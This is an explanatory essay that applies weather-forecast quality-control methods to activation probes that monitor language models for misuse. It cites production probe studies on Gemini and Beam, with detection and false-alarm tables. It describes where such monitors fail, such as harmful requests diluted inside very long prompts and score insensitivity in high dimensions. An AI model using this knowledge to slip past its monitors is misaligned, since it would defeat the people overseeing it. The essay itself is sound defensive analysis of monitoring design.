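In a *background check*, forecasters discard a reading before assimilation if its innovation exceeds a limit, for example four times the expected standard deviation, √S. With S = 5, the limit is about 8.9. The check removes readings corrupted by broken sensors or transmission errors, but it can also remove correct readings when the forecast is unusually bad. Suppose the forecast misses a rapidly deepening storm, and the background variance near the storm is 24 instead of 4. The true value of S is then 25, so a correct reading could easily differ from the background by 9. If the forecaster still assumes S = 5, the check discards this reading, which would have corrected the estimate of the storm.

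A less abrupt method estimates the *probability of gross error*, the chance that a reading is simply wrong. Suppose 1% of readings are gross errors, and their innovations are equally likely to fall anywhere between −20 and 20. With S = 5, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.3% for an innovation of 3 and 82% for an innovation of 9. With S = 25, the probability for an innovation of 9 falls to 1.6%. An up-to-date B from an ensemble can therefore keep the storm reading from being rejected, if the ensemble's spread grows where the forecast is bad.

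### Averages, thresholds and alarms

*Observations monitoring and related diagnostics* (Dahoui, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2021 ECMWF received about 800 million pieces of data a day and actively used about 60 million. That is too many for people to inspect individually, so an automatic system tracks summary statistics for each type of data. These include the number of observations, the average innovation, the average misfit after the analysis, the bias correction and the probability of gross error.

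Averages reveal faults too small to see in single readings. With S = 5, a bias of 1 is less than half the standard deviation of one innovation. The average of 400 independent innovations has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the same bias is about nine standard deviations. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring background errors are correlated.

ECMWF's system raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its expected range. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (Dahoui, Bormann and Isaksen, 2014) describes "soft" limits set five standard deviations from the recent mean, calculated from the last twenty days, excluding the last two days and the extremes. A newer version uses ten days, again excluding the last two. *Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations* (Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues) explains that soft limits catch sudden changes, while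 "hard" limits, recalculated every three months, catch slow drifts. Weather stations and other in situ instruments had no hard limits in that version. Their soft limits adjust quickly to a lasting change, so a station with a persistent fault can stop triggering alarms.

Adaptive bias correction creates a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster adjusts an instrument's correction every day to remove a tenth of its remaining average innovation. After a sudden error of 1 degree, only about 0.35 degrees remain uncorrected ten days later. If the instrument instead drifts by 0.02 degrees a day, the corrected innovations never average more than 0.2 degrees, even after 100 days, when the instrument is 2 degrees off. The drift shows up in the correction, so it is worth monitoring the correction as well as the innovations.

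### A fault in the instrument or in the forecast

An alarm shows that observation and forecast disagree, but someone still has to find the cause. Dahoui and colleagues describe two automatic clues. If the same satellite data trigger alarms in every region of the globe, the data are probably at fault, but an alarm in only one or two neighbouring regions suggests a different cause. The second clue is a large ensemble spread where the alarm occurred, which suggests that the forecast there was uncertain. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (Dahoui and Bormann, 2023) adds a third clue. When independent instruments that measure similar things raise alarms together, as in the example with two innovations of 7, the forecast model has probably missed something.

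In October 2018, the system flagged an infrared channel of CrIS, an instrument on the Suomi NPP satellite, because its innovations over Antarctica had become unusually large. Dahoui and colleagues attribute them to unusually low methane concentrations and a relatively warm stratosphere. Methane absorbs radiation at the channel's wavelength, 7.6 micrometres, so H includes a methane concentration when predicting the reading. If that concentration is too high, the innovations would be large even if the sensor worked perfectly. Treating every alarm as an instrument fault would have meant rejecting data about a real event.

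ECMWF's scientists investigate flagged events before deciding what to do, so the system also has to rank its warnings. Dahoui (2023), in *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies*, reports that the system detects problems well but rates their severity less well.

### False alarms in a million normal cases

A threshold that flags 5% of normal cases raises 50,000 false alarms in a million of them. If the data also contain 100 real faults and the test catches 90, fewer than one alarm in 500 is real. Applied to ECMWF's 60 million active observations, the same threshold would flag about three million normal readings every day.

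A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. With Gaussian errors, a limit of five standard deviations produces about 0.6 false alarms per million readings. A fault that shifts a reading by three standard deviations crosses the 5% threshold 85% of the time, but the stricter limit only 2% of the time. Averaging readings avoids much of this trade-off if the fault lasts long enough to affect many of them.

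Another remedy is a second, more careful check of whatever the first one flags. If the second check wrongly confirms 1% of 50,000 false alarms, 500 remain. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

### Activations and their typical range

The formula for the normalized innovation can also score a language model's activation vector h against a large sample of ordinary activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ:

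(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

This is the square of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far h is from the average relative to the usual variation in each direction. Computing the score requires no examples of misuse. But it compares h with μ, an average over all texts, whereas a forecaster compares each reading with a prediction for that place and time.

In an earlier example, an activation averaged 3 for English and −3 for French, with a variance of 1 within each language and 10 overall. If its value is −3 while the model reads English, the Mahalanobis score is 9/10 = 0.9, well within the normal range. A monitor that predicted 3 for English text would instead calculate (−6)²/1 = 36. Meteorological Technology International's *CAMS global forecasting system to check atmospheric composition observations automatically* reports the same advantage in weather data, where departures from a short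 forecast reveal problems more clearly than absolute values do.

The score also becomes less sensitive as the number of coordinates grows. For a Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates, the score averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of five standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25, which is well within the score's normal variation.

A trained probe measures a shift along a single direction much better than the Mahalanobis score does. A linear probe for misuse calculates w·h + b, with the direction w and the constant b chosen to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. It may miss a new kind of problem that moves the activations in other directions. Like the Mahalanobis score, an ordinary probe's score isn't compared with a prediction for the current text, so operators set the alarm threshold from the typical range of scores on harmless text.

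An operator could supply a prediction by training a second network to estimate the activations from part of the context. Its errors on known prompts would give the S needed for the normalized innovation test. A perfect predictor given the model's full context would produce innovations of zero. If the predictor were given only the user's messages, large innovations could reveal the influence of an instruction the user didn't write. This is an inference from the forecasters' test, but the innovations might mostly reflect ordinary instructions.

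### Probes in production

Laboratories have adopted probes mainly because they require little computation. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported in 2025 that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can tolerate more false alarms because its flags don't lead to refusals. This system cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4, and the team then added linear probes to reduce it further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, two stages of automated investigation and a human response.

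Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on changed inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that often contained more than 900,000 tokens of code, with a harmful request somewhere in the text.

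The table shows how often each method missed an attack in these long prompts, and how often it flagged harmless long prompts and harmless multi-turn conversations about security. In the last column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are very rare.

| Method | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, security chats | Weighted error |
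|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

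Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes the signal. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 ordinary ones score −1, the average is −0.999. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If an ordinary token crosses the threshold once in a million times, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens triggers an alarm about 59% of the time, assuming the tokens are independent. For further work, Kramár and colleagues chose the version that calculates a weighted average within each ten-token window, then takes the highest result. It nearly matched the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

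Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the text. When they sent only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars overlap for most of these comparisons.

### False-alarm rates on other traffic

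A threshold that works on one set of conversations can raise many more false alarms on another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) developed ICP, a probe for Reflection AI's language model Beam. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their test set, 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, and about 19% of harmless sessions from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain.

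If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a million sessions would include 100 harmful ones. Going by its test results, ICP would catch about 94 of them. At its false-alarm rate for ordinary coding, it would also flag about 5,600 harmless sessions, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. At the higher false-alarm rate from the test set, fewer than 0.2% would be real.

Running ICP slowed Beam slightly, by an amount that depended on the hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on a separate graphics processor reduced the number of tokens Beam produced per second by 0.6%. Running it on the same processor as Beam reduced that number by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

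### Carrying information from one token to the next

A forecaster never judges today's observations without yesterday's information, which reaches the present through the background. Some probes also carry a running estimate forward. The running average in Gemini's table has the form

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + ½(sₜ − aₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the linear probe's score for token t. This is the one-variable update formula with a fixed gain of ½, and it uses the previous average as the background. The memory is short, since a token's weight falls to about a thousandth after ten more tokens.

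This version missed 5% of attacks in multi-turn conversations, compared with 63% for the plain average, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security chats. Kramár and colleagues set its threshold using only short prompts, so a stricter threshold might have worked better. The set of harmless chats seems to have been small, because every percentage for it is a multiple of 1/61.

ICP learns what to remember. It compresses each activation vector into 64 features, which update a memory of 128 numbers:

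mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + zₜ(cₜ − mₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is a proposed new value for the memory, and zₜ is a gain between 0 and 1. The network calculates both from the current token's features, separately for each number in the memory. The probe learns during training when to keep old information and when to replace it. This resembles a Kalman update, but the probe doesn't predict the next activation or estimate its own error.

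Alfano and colleagues compared it with probes that used other kinds of memory or no memory. Their score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and measures performance only at false-alarm rates up to 10%.

| Probe | Finding harmful passages | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, learned memory | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Full attention to earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| No memory | 0.835 | 0.939 |
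| Weighted average of all earlier tokens | 0.786 | 0.930 |

The learned memory clearly helped to locate harmful passages. At the 5% setting, ICP found 93% of them and the probe without memory found 83%, though ICP also flagged slightly more harmless passages (10.8% against 8.7%). The gain in deciding whether a session contained any harm was barely larger than the uncertainty in the scores, probably because Beam's attention already brings earlier text into each activation, which gives even a probe without memory some access to the context. The weighted average did worse than no memory, probably because old passages diluted the current one.

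Detection became less accurate for every method as the preceding text grew longer. ICP remained the most accurate at every length. However, only 29 of the test sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens, and the longer sessions may also have differed in content.

A monitor's memory of earlier harm can also make it flag harmless passages. ICP flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these passages and found that many looked harmful, so the language model that labelled the data had probably missed them. ICP's memory of earlier passages could explain some of the other flags.

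A monitor that used Bayes' rule to update the odds of misuse after every turn could overstate them by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and a high probe score is 20 times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. If the scores are independent evidence, three high scores raise the odds to 8,000 to 10,000, or a probability of 44%. But a security engineer's legitimate questions may produce a high score in every turn for the same reason, and then the second and third scores add little to the first.
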